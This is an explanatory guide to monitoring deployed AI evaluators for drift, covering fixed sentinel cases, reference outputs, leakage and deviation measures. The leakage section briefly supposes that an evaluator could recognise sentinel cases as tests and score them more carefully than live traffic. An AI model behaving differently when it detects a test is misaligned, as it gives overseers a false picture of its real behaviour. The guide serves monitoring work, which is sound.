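# Monitoring deployed AI evaluators with fixed reference cases and drift alerts

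## AI evaluators and why their scores change after deployment

An AI evaluator is a language model, together with its prompt, rubric and settings, that scores other systems' outputs or marks them as pass or fail. Researchers often call it a large language model (LLM) judge. Companies use evaluators to monitor the quality of chatbots that write more text than people could read, and researchers use them to rank models on benchmarks. Both uses assume that the same material will get about the same score over time, but often it doesn't. Scores can change without notice when a provider replaces the underlying model or a colleague makes small edits to the prompt. Evaluator drift is any change over time, sudden or gradual, in how an evaluator scores unchanged material. One safeguard is to re-score a fixed set of cases on a schedule and investigate when the scores change too much.

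A company might use an AI evaluator to score its chatbot's replies to customer emails. For each email, the evaluator receives the customer's message, the chatbot's reply and a rubric, which might give 40 points for correct facts, 30 for solving the problem, 20 for following the refund policy and 10 for tone. It writes a short justification and ends with a score from 0 to 100. A small program extracts the score, and a dashboard shows the weekly average. *Graders*, OpenAI's documentation for a service it is now retiring, describes a similar setup as a configuration file that specifies the model, the instruction messages, the permitted score range, the passing score and the text generation settings. The number on the dashboard depends on every line of such a file as well as on the chatbot's replies.

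### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

Suppose the evaluator scores one reply five times and returns 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84. The mean, or average, is 80. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. The squared distances from 80 are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, which add up to 40. Dividing by one less than the number of scores gives 40 / 4 = 10, and the square root of 10 gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

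The standard error is how much the mean would typically vary between batches of scores collected in the same way. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, so here it is 3.2 / √5, or about 1.4 points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many scores.

Scores of live traffic vary much more because the replies themselves differ in quality. With a standard deviation of 15 and 400 replies a week, the standard error of the weekly average is 15 / √400 = 0.75. About 95% of the time, the average falls within two standard errors of its long-run value. The difference between two such weeks has a standard error of √(0.75² + 0.75²), or about 1.06, so a one-point drop is unremarkable, while a drop from 82 to 76 is nearly six standard errors and almost certainly real. The formula assumes that the scores are independent. Fifty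 near-identical complaints about one outage carry less information than fifty unrelated emails. The standard error doesn't show why the average fell.

### The parts of the instrument

An evaluator has at least six parts that can change while the replies stay exactly as they were.

| Part | In the support example | A change that leaves the replies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The language model that does the scoring | The provider retires it and the company moves to its successor |
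| Prompt | The instructions around the rubric | Someone deletes a sentence about not inflating scores |
| Rubric | The criteria, their points and the 0–100 scale | The scale becomes 0 to 5 |
| Decoding settings | The randomness of word choice, the length limit | Randomness goes up |
| Parser | The program that extracts the number | A new rule turns unreadable answers into 0 |
| Serving stack | The provider's hardware and software | The provider groups requests differently |

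Replacing the model behind an evaluator can change its scores dramatically. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave twenty models the same task of reviewing submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, and measured the share of papers each model rated on the accept side of a four-point scale. That share fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 on a random sample of 183 papers, and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 papers. Running the same version twice moved at most five papers between the accept and reject sides, so chance doesn't explain these drops.

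Most of this was a severity shift, a change in an evaluator's average score for the same material. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings correlated at 0.73 (1 would mean an identical order), though the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. The order also changed somewhat, since two runs of a single Opus version correlated more closely, at 0.87 or better, on a smaller sample.

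Newer models do not always score more harshly than the versions they replace, so a company cannot plan for a shift in one direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested this on research proposals, changing only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in three families of downloadable models. Qwen 3.6 scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5. The mean also rose from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, but the newer model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, while still writing a specific justification for each. Someone monitoring only the mean would have seen a more lenient evaluator and missed that its scores barely separated sound proposals from flawed ones. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found severity shifts at all five version changes it examined.

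In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether a replacement evaluator is more accurate than the model it replaces. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, M2 to M2.7. The models judged four datasets with known labels: 419 adversarial comparisons from LLMBar, 894 comparisons from PandaLM, 1,997 human preferences from Chatbot Arena and 200 graded technical answers. For each step from one model to the next, the researchers used a paired test, which sets aside the cases where both models are right or both are wrong and checks whether the remaining cases favour one model more than chance would.

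Across 18 of these tests, two gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Both came from moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size, which raised accuracy on LLMBar, for instance, from 0.463 to 0.617. No step between adjacent MiniMax releases produced a reliable gain, and the differences in pairwise accuracy never exceeded 0.022. No evaluator ranked first on every dataset.

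This is good evidence that upgrades are not automatically improvements. It is weaker evidence about drift, because Yang and colleagues measured agreement with labels, not the level of scores. Two equally accurate evaluators can still disagree on many cases, and a company's average score could jump after a release that didn't change accuracy.

An evaluator's scores can change when someone edits its prompt, and people edit prompts more casually than they replace models. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a study by Zhu for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR conference, ChatGPT scored the same eight stored Gemini outputs under three versions of the evaluator's prompt. The average score out of 10 was 0 under the first version, 8 under the second and 10 under the third. All eight outputs failed a check for required sections under the first prompt, and none failed it under the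 later two.

Eight outputs from one pairing of models can't establish how large such shifts usually are, but they do show that editing the evaluator's prompt can move a score from one end of the scale to the other. In the same study, when the prompts that generated the outputs made the required format implicit instead of explicit, format failures rose from 8 in 48 to 34 in 48, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. Part of that drop may be due to the evaluator's prompt rather than a worse product. If the first evaluator prompt also produced those scores, as its label "v0" suggests, eight of the 34 failures would disappear under either later wording of that prompt. Zhu advises teams to keep the evaluator's version fixed and never to pool scores across versions of its prompt.

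Effects are smaller in larger samples, but not negligible. When Guo removed one sentence telling the models not to inflate or deflate scores, the accept share rose by 8 to 21 points in the four models tested. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used ten questions and two evaluators, and found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases.

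An evaluator's scores may shift when a rubric's numeric scale changes, even though the numbers are only supposed to label the rubric's descriptions. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the scale and converted all the results to a common 0–100 range. Moving from a 0–5 to a 0–100 scale lowered the average on one set of open-ended chat prompts from 97.4 to 93.3 and raised it on a set of mathematics problems from 86.5 to 87.8. Some of the change could be run-to-run noise.

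A second experiment, reported in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), accounted for noise. The researchers reversed the scoring scale, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, and compared the resulting disagreement with the disagreement between two identical runs. Reversing the scale caused noticeably more disagreement in 30 of 35 combinations of evaluator and benchmark. One evaluator, Gemma-4-31B, gave the same summary the same score 98% of the time when the run was repeated unchanged, but only 81% of the time after the reversal.

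Temperature, the best-known decoding setting, controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small check in which 30 items were each scored five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The items' order by mean score tracked their true level equally well at all three temperatures. So a higher temperature mainly adds scatter, which averaging over many cases can reduce.

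The parser, which extracts the score from the evaluator's output, can change scores even when the evaluator's judgements stay the same. OpenAI's grader records a 0 whenever the model's output is not a number. If 2% of the support evaluator's answers became unreadable and were scored 0, an average of 80 would fall to 78.4. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parser that searched each verdict for CORRECT before searching for INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the parser recorded every wrong answer as right. The researchers caught the bug because a very small model had apparently scored 100% on a trivia test.

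Parsers can also fail because of problems in the evaluator's output. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of one evaluator's verdicts were unreadable because overlong answers hit the length limit before reaching the verdict. Requiring a structured output format almost eliminated the problem.

**Serving stack.** An evaluator's verdicts can vary even when the model version, settings and inputs stay the same. Ayyagari fixed the model version, set the temperature to 0 and submitted identical comparisons ten times through one cloud platform. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts differed from one run to another, depending on the evaluator and the benchmark. The likely causes are variation in hardware and rounding differences that depend on how the servers group requests, but the experiment did not isolate them. For the main evaluator, the differences largely averaged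 out, and the same models ranked highest in every run.

A lasting change in the stack would be more serious, because averaging doesn't remove it. Faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded its models' answers for a time in 2025. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports an evaluator effect that appeared with a dated GPT-4o version in May 2026 but in none of the eight repeat runs in June under the same version name. Liu infers an unannounced update. This is a single case with an inferred cause, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat a fixed version name as proof that the evaluator hasn't changed.

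### Three causes of a falling average

The support company's weekly average has dropped from 82 to 76. The evaluator may have changed in any of the ways above, so that last month's replies would also score 76 today. The chatbot may have got worse, perhaps because an update made it invent refund rules. Or both may be unchanged, and customers may be asking about different things.

The average score can also change because the mix of requests changes, even if the replies are as good as before and the evaluator scores each one the same way. Suppose replies about passwords average 90 and replies about billing disputes average 70. With 60% passwords and 40% disputes, the overall average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82. If a price rise brings in more billing disputes and the mix becomes 30% passwords and 70% disputes, the average falls to 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76.

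Sorting the emails by topic would expose this change of mix. It would not separate the other two causes, because a harsher evaluator and a worse chatbot both lower the scores within each topic. Causes can also cancel out, which is arguably worse. If the chatbot improves while the evaluator becomes harsher, the average may stay flat, so nobody investigates. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes an experiment on telling the system's drift from the evaluator's.

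### The sentinel check

A sentinel check has the evaluator rescore a fixed set of cases, so changes in the product or its customers can't affect the scores. The company stores some emails with the chatbot's original replies, and for each it keeps a reference output, the score or verdict against which it will compare later results. Each stored input is a sentinel case, and the whole frozen, versioned collection is the sentinel set. The evaluator scores the set again every day or week. A change larger than the usual scatter must come from some part of the evaluator, and a change above a chosen size triggers an alert. The idea is much older than language models. Clinical laboratories run control samples of known concentration through their analysers alongside patients' blood, and if a control reads wrong, they hold back the results until they find out why. Testing companies mix essays that experts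 have already scored into the queues of human graders, who can't tell them from the rest, to detect when a grader has become stricter or more generous. These checks can miss changes that the control material doesn't cover. A blood sample with normal sugar reveals little about an analyser that misreads high values, and a sentinel set of easy password questions could miss an evaluator that has changed only on billing disputes.

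## Choosing the fixed cases and their reference outputs

The support company would do better to choose the cases for its sentinel set deliberately, starting with the score range, than to take a random sample of last month's emails. Most emails in a random sample would be ordinary questions with good replies, so the company would learn little about how the evaluator treats bad replies, rare topics or replies close to the pass mark.

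An evaluator can become harsher at one end of the scale and more lenient at the other. When Zhang and Yang moved from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the newer model scored weak research proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. A sentinel set drawn from only one of these groups would have missed the opposite shift in the other. In a mixed pool, the two shifts nearly cancelled, leaving a gap of 0.11 that could have been due to chance. The set therefore needs cases with low, middling and high scores, and whoever monitors the evaluator has to check each group separately as well as the total.

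The way cases are selected can even create the appearance of drift. Testing organisations check their graders by having them rescore old answers. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which the graders award 1 or 2 points at random the second time, whatever the original score. If half of the chosen answers originally scored 1 and half scored 2, the average stays at 1.5 and nothing seems to have changed. If 90% scored 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the graders look harsher. If 80% scored 1, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and they look more lenient.

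Real evaluators are less random, but a milder version of this affects any case that someone picks because of a single high or low score. A reply that scored 98 partly by luck will probably score lower next time. The company can avoid the problem by scoring those cases again several times and using only the new results as its baseline. The baseline is the evaluator's results from repeated runs on the sentinel set when the company last accepted the evaluator as sound.

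The cases should also cover different topics, because an evaluator can fail on one kind of material and work on another. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave nearly all research proposals the same score but could still tell good from bad on a set of code reviews. The support company would want cases on passwords, billing disputes, refunds and any other topic where a wrong score would matter. Cases at the same score level should also differ in style. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the US testing organisation ETS, recommends sample answers that cover every score and a variety of approaches at each one, plus some that are off-topic or otherwise hard to score.

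Where possible, the cases should be real emails with the personal details removed. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* (Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues, 2021) similarly advises that control materials should behave as much like patient samples as possible. Zhang and Yang's sentinel set had 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 natural ones. The Gemma shift was nearly three times as large on this set as on the ordinary pool (0.30 against 0.11 standard deviations). A deliberately assembled set can therefore detect a change but may misstate how much live scores have moved.

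### Why easy cases hide drift

Suppose the pass mark is 70, repeated scores of the same reply have a standard deviation of 3, and the evaluator becomes 4 points harsher. A good reply whose average score falls from 90 to 86 still passes every time, and a bad one that falls from 30 to 26 still fails. But when a reply's average falls from 72 to 68, its chance of passing drops from about 75% to 25%. If the company stores only verdicts, a set of clearly good and clearly bad replies will show no change, even though many live replies near the pass mark start to fail.

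Storing the numeric scores makes the fall from 90 to 86 visible. It doesn't help at the ends of the scale, because a reply that already scores 100 can't score higher when the evaluator becomes more lenient.

Borderline cases can flip between pass and fail even when nothing has changed. The reply averaging 72 failed a quarter of the time even before the shift. Separating a real change from this noise takes repeated runs or many such cases, and the number needed depends on how small a change the company wants to catch.

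A sentinel case is wasted if any plausible version of the evaluator would pass it. Research on ranking chatbots has found a similar problem. Some benchmarks save money by comparing every model with one fixed model, called an anchor, instead of with all the others. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as the anchor. Middling models tended to reproduce the full ranking best, and the strongest and weakest models did worst. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better. These anchors are models rather than stored cases, so the numbers don't carry over to sentinel cases.

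### Severe failures

Some easy cases still belong in the set because a wrong verdict on them would be serious. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a large pool of such cases built by MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each of its evaluators checks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or praising poor work. The evaluators had been raising so many false flags that analysts couldn't find the real problems. The team softened the rubrics, chose a model for each evaluator and, for most evaluators, required several runs to agree before failing a reply. These changes risked letting terrible replies through.

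To guard against that, the team assembled 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each of 21 evaluators. In one, a student discloses thoughts of self-harm in an essay, and the AI gives feedback on the essay without acknowledging the disclosure. In a milder one, a student asks why mitochondria are called the powerhouse of the cell, and the AI says only that they make energy, "which is important".

The team first chose the failures that each evaluator should catch. It used language models to draft user messages, which people reviewed, and then prompted models to write bad replies. Commercial models refused to write realistic failures on subjects such as self-harm and abuse, so the team wrote those by hand with some help from another model, WizardLM. A person reviewed every case, and several AI judges also had to agree that the reply was a failure. The team dropped any case that reviewers considered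 borderline or on which people and judges disagreed.

Before the changes, the evaluators caught between 73% and 100% of their severe cases, and afterwards all 21 caught 100%. The pool also helped the team reject bad rubrics. One candidate rubric, for example, passed a reply that answered a distressed student's academic question but ignored the distress.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team required full capture from its most critical evaluators before deploying them, and AI judges helped select the cases. For an evaluator with only 12 cases, a perfect result is statistically compatible with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues present the pool as a check on obvious failures only, which seems right.

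A pool of failures also can't reveal an evaluator that has become too harsh, since one that fails everything gets a perfect score. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and severe failures alone would not have exposed the fault. The company uses a second set with 2,482 synthetic cases, most of which should pass, to catch this kind of fault. A sentinel set likewise needs good replies that must pass, in addition to the bad ones that must fail.

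### Three kinds of reference output

A deviation is the difference between a new result and the reference output or baseline. Its meaning depends on where the reference came from.

| Reference output | What a deviation means | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A score that human experts agreed on | The evaluator disagrees with people | Whether the disagreement is new |
| The evaluator's own accepted score | The evaluator has changed | Whether the change is for better or worse |
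| The verdict that a planted defect requires | The evaluator has missed a known defect | How it treats other defects |

**Human labels.** Suppose experts gave a reply 60, the evaluator gave it 66 when the company accepted it, and the evaluator now gives it 71. The evaluator is now 11 points above the experts, but only 5 of those points are new. An alert based on the whole gap would go off on the first day. *Who Drifted* avoids this by recording the average gap between evaluator and human labels at the start, then testing whether later gaps differ from it. Human labels are expensive, but they show whether a changed evaluator has moved towards human judgement or away from it.

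**The evaluator's own scores** can serve as reference outputs. They cost almost nothing and can cover any case, but they may have been wrong from the start. In one test in *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, each AI judge accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps it saw, excluding one model's answers. A judge like that could match its baseline perfectly for years. If the company replaced it with a better one, the sentinel set would show a large deviation, and the company would need other evidence to know that the change was an improvement.

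Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models*, proposes a panel that relies mostly on this kind of reference to help hospitals notice when a chatbot changes how it treats sensitive subjects. In each of 190 trials, the chatbot has to imagine two things as solids of the same size and choose the harder one. Ten of the things are materials, from marshmallow to steel, and five are concepts: life, kindness, silence, justice and death. A Bradley–Terry model, which converts paired comparisons into positions on a single scale, then places everything between marshmallow at 0 and steel at 100.

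ChatGPT 5.4 rated the hardness of life at 6 and of death at 87. There is no right answer to whether death is harder than porcelain, so a different answer next month would show only that the model had changed. Comparisons between materials do have right answers, and a second, locally hosted model got some of them wrong, such as rating a polycarbonate sheet as harder than steel.

ChatGPT chose the same winner in all 64 pairs that it judged more than once, and a broader change of prompt reversed the winner in 3 of 36 pairs. But Harada collected the main results in a single session, on 25 March 2026, and so did not observe any drift. Repeatable answers within a session are necessary for detecting drift later, but they don't prove that the panel would detect it. It is also unclear whether the supposed hardness of death is related to how well a chatbot talks to a dying patient. Harada acknowledges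 this and suggests that later panels use clinical scales such as urgency or empathy.

The support company could create a fixed case by planting a defect in a good reply, such as changing the time customers have to request a refund from 30 days to 60. The evaluator should mark the altered reply down, so no one has to rate it to establish the correct result. *EngTrace* planted defects in 120 sound answers, changing one digit in 60 of them and misstating a rule or formula in the other 60. Each judge saw the altered step and, separately, the original. A defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step but not the original, so a judge got no credit for flagging everything.

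Someone has to check that the alteration is a defect. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judges of answers drawn from source documents, changes a fact in the documents and applies five checks before using the case, including whether the change makes a different answer correct. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting AI evaluators, specifies how each type of alteration is expected to affect the verdict. This also allows for harmless edits, such as a paraphrase, that are expected to have no effect.

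Each case must also include the material the evaluator needs to find the defect. On one fact-checking dataset in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the best judge without the material needed to check an answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is guessing, while the worst judge with that material reached 0.775. If the refund case doesn't include the refund policy, the evaluator can only guess, so a missed defect isn't evidence of drift.

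The company can use more than one kind of reference in the same set. It can store the evaluator's accepted scores for every case, then add human labels for cases where experts agree and required verdicts for cases where the company has planted a defect.

### Disputed labels

Three experts might give one reply scores of 58, 60 and 62, and another reply scores of 40, 60 and 80. Both replies have a median score of 60. If the evaluator gives each reply 75, that is well above every expert's score for the first reply but within the range of expert scores for the second. A company that stored only the medians would record the same 15-point error for both.

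This much disagreement is common. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three software engineering datasets that researchers had used to test AI evaluators. In one, six people rated 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers explain a change to code, from 0 to 4. All six agreed on how well the message described the change in only 8.5% of cases. For nearly half the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. Across all three datasets, more than a third of the items lacked high consensus on every criterion.

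He and colleagues measure disagreement on each item in two ways. The range is the highest rating minus the lowest, and majority agreement is the share of raters who gave the median or most common score. Both are easy to compute if the company keeps every individual rating. The company should also record who gave each rating, when, and under which version of the guidelines.

Ignoring disagreement among human raters can lead to wrong conclusions about evaluators. On code summaries that people disagreed about, GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge content better than the human raters did. When He and colleagues put one of the human raters in its place, the same apparent advantage appeared, so it came from how they had selected the items. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that when items are ambiguous, standard validation methods can select an evaluator that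 performs up to 34% worse than the one an alternative method would select.

Many of the borderline cases that best reveal drift are also the ones people dispute. MagicSchool left borderline cases out of its severe pool, which made sense there. For a general sentinel set, it is better to keep them and use the evaluator's own accepted scores as the reference. A deviation then means that something has changed, and the company doesn't have to claim to know the right score. Human labels can be reserved for cases where the raters nearly agree, including those where they agree that a reply is close to the pass mark.

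### How cases age

A reference output can become wrong while the case and the evaluator stay the same. If the company extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, the reply with the planted defect becomes correct. An evaluator with the new policy in its prompt will pass it, and the sentinel check will report a missed defect. *Who Drifted* notes that its own method has this limit. Once the human standard has moved, a growing gap no longer means that the evaluator has drifted.

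Cases can also stop resembling live traffic, for example when customers start asking about a new product. Regular review addresses both problems. McCaffrey and colleagues advise testing organisations to re-examine sample answers and their agreed scores, and to remove those that no longer fit the standard. In one of their illustrative programmes, staff review the statistics every quarter and flag any sample answer to which fewer than 60% of graders give exactly the agreed score. An expert then rereads it. Low agreement alone isn't a sufficient reason to remove an answer, since the graders may be wrong.

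When the support company changes a policy or rubric, it should immediately review every affected case. Whoever corrects a reference output should save the corrected set as a new version. Otherwise, a later reader could mistake the correction for a change in the evaluator.

### Leakage

Leakage means that the evaluator, or the people who adjust it, have been exposed to the sentinel cases in a way that makes its results on them unrepresentative. The most common cause is tuning. If an engineer pastes a sentinel case and its correct score into the prompt as a worked example, almost any model will then score that case correctly, however much its other scores have drifted. Repeatedly rewording the prompt until the evaluator scores the sentinel cases correctly has a similar but weaker effect.

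MagicSchool's larger set has this weakness because the team compared candidate configurations on the same 2,482 cases that it used to report the final results. The median share of cases that an evaluator flagged fell from 1.9% to 0.04%, but Rohlfs and colleagues warn that the improvement may not fully carry over to new material. In laboratory testing, similarly, *Research and discussion on the evaluation scheme of reagent lot‐to‐lot differences* notes that the control samples supplied with a chemical reagent may be "optimized" to give correct results with each new batch, while patients' results shift.

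The company should therefore separate its sentinel cases from its tuning data before tuning starts, and keep near-copies of the same email on the same side of the split. If someone later edits the prompt to fix the result on a sentinel case, that case has become tuning data and needs replacing.

Cases can also enter a model's training data, especially if they come from a public benchmark. Zhang and Yang tested for this by asking models to identify research proposals and checking the titles they gave. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. Asking a model whether it has seen a proposal is not enough, because Gemma 3 answered that it recognised proposals 36% of the time but could not name them correctly.

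It is less clear how much recognition affects scores. The gap between old and new versions was 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognised proposals, but those proposals were also older and better, which could explain the difference. Disguising the titles cut recognition from 29% to 3%, but the gap changed too little to distinguish from chance. Zhang and Yang call this their weakest finding. Using private cases is still an easy precaution.

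MagicSchool kept its severe cases in restricted storage, did not use them for training and declined to publish them. A company that rents its evaluator sends the cases to the provider at every check, so it should also make sure that the contract bars the provider from training on them.

An evaluator might also detect that a case is a test even if it has never seen that case before. Sentinel cases could be recognisable because they arrive in a batch at midnight, carry labels such as "test_017" or contain absurdly bad replies. If the evaluator scores such material more carefully, its sentinel scores will be a poor guide to its live ones. The remedy is to send the cases in the same format as live emails and mix them in with the day's traffic, as testing organisations do with old essays.

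### Replacing cases in overlapping batches

Every sentinel set eventually needs replacing because of ageing and leakage. But if the company replaces the whole set at once and the average score drops from 74 to 70, it can't tell whether the new cases are harder or the evaluator has changed.

The company should score the old and new sets side by side for a while. If the same evaluator averages 74 on the old set and 70 on the new one in the same week, the four-point difference comes from the cases. If the new set averages 67 a month later, the company should compare that with 70. The 67 corresponds to roughly 71 on the old set.

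Laboratories do the same with new batches of control material. *Quality Controls in Ligand Binding Assays* recommends testing the new batch against the existing one in at least two independent runs, with both batches measured using the same calibration. *Impact of using cross-over CV and mean for two different lots* describes pooling the results from both batches during the overlap, so that monitoring can continue while the new batch has little history.

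The four-point conversion assumes that any later change would affect both sets equally. Relying on that is risky, because in the Gemma example weak proposals lost points while strong ones gained them. It is safer to replace perhaps a quarter of the cases at a time, matching each new case to the topic and score level of the one it replaces. The company can then compare results on the other three quarters directly with earlier ones, without a conversion. It should also leave the evaluator unchanged during the overlap and treat resetting the baseline after an accepted change as a separate step.

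If people dispute when the evaluator changed, the company can rerun a batch of retired cases and compare the results with its records. Once it no longer needs the cases for that, it can give those whose labels are still correct to the people who tune the evaluator.

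## Running the cases and measuring deviation

A sentinel check only works if the stored cases go through the same steps as live traffic. Suppose the support company has 50 sentinel cases and runs them every weekday. A scheduler puts each frozen case into the queue that live replies use, so the same code looks up the refund policy, fills in the prompt, calls the model and extracts the score. A separate script would be easier to write, but it would contain its own copies of the prompt and settings, and an engineer could change the live copies without updating the script's.

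The calls have to bypass any cache of earlier answers. Some pipelines save money by returning a stored answer to a repeated request, and a sentinel case is the same request every time. With the cache on, the company could replace the model and still get yesterday's scores. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, turned off response caching for this reason when they measured how well evaluators agreed with themselves. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem because the provider reuses only the processed input and generates a new answer.

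The monitor submits each case several times, say three, because a single score is partly random. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing evaluators, also duplicates each item and compares the scores, so any difference must come from the evaluator, not the content. Shuffling the calls helps keep a brief provider problem from affecting all three copies of one case.

For every call, the pipeline saves the exact text it sent, the raw answer, the extracted score, the time, the model version that the provider reported, and the versions of the prompt, settings, parser and sentinel set. *LLM Judges as Raters* saved all of its 110,571 calls word for word, because the provider offered no way to fix the random seed and reproduce an answer. The study also had every evaluator score the same 12 essays at three points during data collection. Partway through, the provider withdrew one model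 version, and all 12 calls to it failed.

The live parser then extracts the scores. The company should list missing and unreadable answers separately, because counting them as 0 would make the evaluator look harsh and dropping them would hide the problem. Finally, the pipeline subtracts each case's baseline from its new score and stores the differences without overwriting the baseline.

### Where the cases enter the pipeline

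The company could store each case as its raw inputs (the customer's message, the reply and the order record) or as the finished text that the evaluator last received. Finished text is more convenient, but using it means the check skips every step that assembles the evaluator's input.

*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in those steps. The evaluator had to decide whether one step in a recorded run of an AI agent, which carries out tasks by calling software tools, was wrong. A program called a renderer turned each recording into text. It copied the agent's written messages but left out the structured field that held the tool calls. Agents often write nothing when they call a tool, so 53 of the 60 steps reached the evaluator blank.

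The pipeline's own checks all passed. Each file matched its recorded hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. This match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. The files also passed two checking programs written separately from the same plan.

Omitting the calls distorted a test of whether evaluators flag more errors when they can read the rest of the recording. With the calls missing, the extra context seemed to raise Claude Opus 5's flags by 15 on wrong steps and by 2 on correct ones, a difference of 13. With the calls restored, the difference was 2.

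The verdicts also didn't show that anything was missing. Claude Opus 5 declined to judge the 26 wrong steps that were blank, which at least looks odd. The other four evaluators flagged between 7 and 20 of those steps as errors, but they also flagged between 7 and 22 of the 27 blank steps that were correct.

Suppose the company's code stopped sending the evaluator the record of refunds that the chatbot had issued. Live replies such as "Done, your money is on its way" would lose points because the evaluator would have no evidence of the refund. Sentinel cases stored as finished text would still contain the old record, so their scores would not drop. Among cases stored as raw material, those that depend on the record would lose points too.

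Xia and colleagues recommend a direct test, which renders a message whose action appears only in the structured field and compares the resulting text with the source. This test is more certain and doesn't require calling the evaluator.

A drawback of raw cases is that a legitimate edit to the refund policy changes the text the evaluator receives, even though the case is meant to stay fixed. This is one reason to save the exact text of every call. If today's text differs from the baseline's, something changed before the evaluator received it.

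The run should also stop when one of its steps fails. Otherwise, a sentinel run could score last week's files and still look normal. In tests with a dummy program in place of the evaluator, the pipeline continued after a failed build and delivered defective or outdated files. Three added controls stopped 18 of 19 planted faults, and the remaining one was an old script that never ran.

### Four measures of deviation

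For each case, let d be its new score minus its baseline score, using averages if there were several calls. With n cases, the two simplest measures are:

- mean signed deviation = (sum of all d) / n
- mean absolute deviation = (sum of all d, ignoring minus signs) / n

In the table below, the pass mark is 70.

| Case | Baseline | New score | d | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password, good reply | 92 | 96 | +4 | pass, pass |
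| Password, poor reply | 35 | 43 | +8 | fail, fail |
| Refund, borderline reply | 66 | 74 | +8 | fail, pass |
| Billing, good reply | 84 | 78 | −6 | pass, pass |
| Billing, very good reply | 88 | 81 | −7 | pass, pass |
| Billing, borderline reply | 73 | 66 | −7 | pass, fail |

The signed deviations add up to 0, so the average score hasn't changed. Four of the six replies pass before and after, so the pass rate hasn't changed either. But the evaluator has become harsher on billing and more lenient on everything else, and the mean absolute deviation is 40 / 6, or about 6.7 points.

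Cancellation on this scale happens in practice. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run without changing anything. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

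Positive and negative differences can't cancel in the mean absolute deviation, but it is never zero, because scores vary even when the evaluator hasn't changed. If the differences follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 8, their mean absolute deviation is about 6.4. If every score then rises by 2 points, the signed mean rises by 2, but the mean absolute deviation rises only to about 6.6, so it is poor at detecting small shifts in severity. The company needs both measures, and it should compare the mean absolute deviation with its usual value instead of with zero.

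Verdict flips are the cases that cross the pass mark, and the company should count pass-to-fail and fail-to-pass separately. The table has one of each, so a net count would show no change. Separate counts also show what kind of change has happened. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to return only a verdict, without reasoning (and dropped some other instructions), 41.6% of outcomes changed, but 31.4% of prompts became ties and only 4.0% switched winner. The total alone could suggest that the evaluator had started choosing at random. Counting flips misses any change that stays on one side of the mark, such as the fall from 88 to 81.

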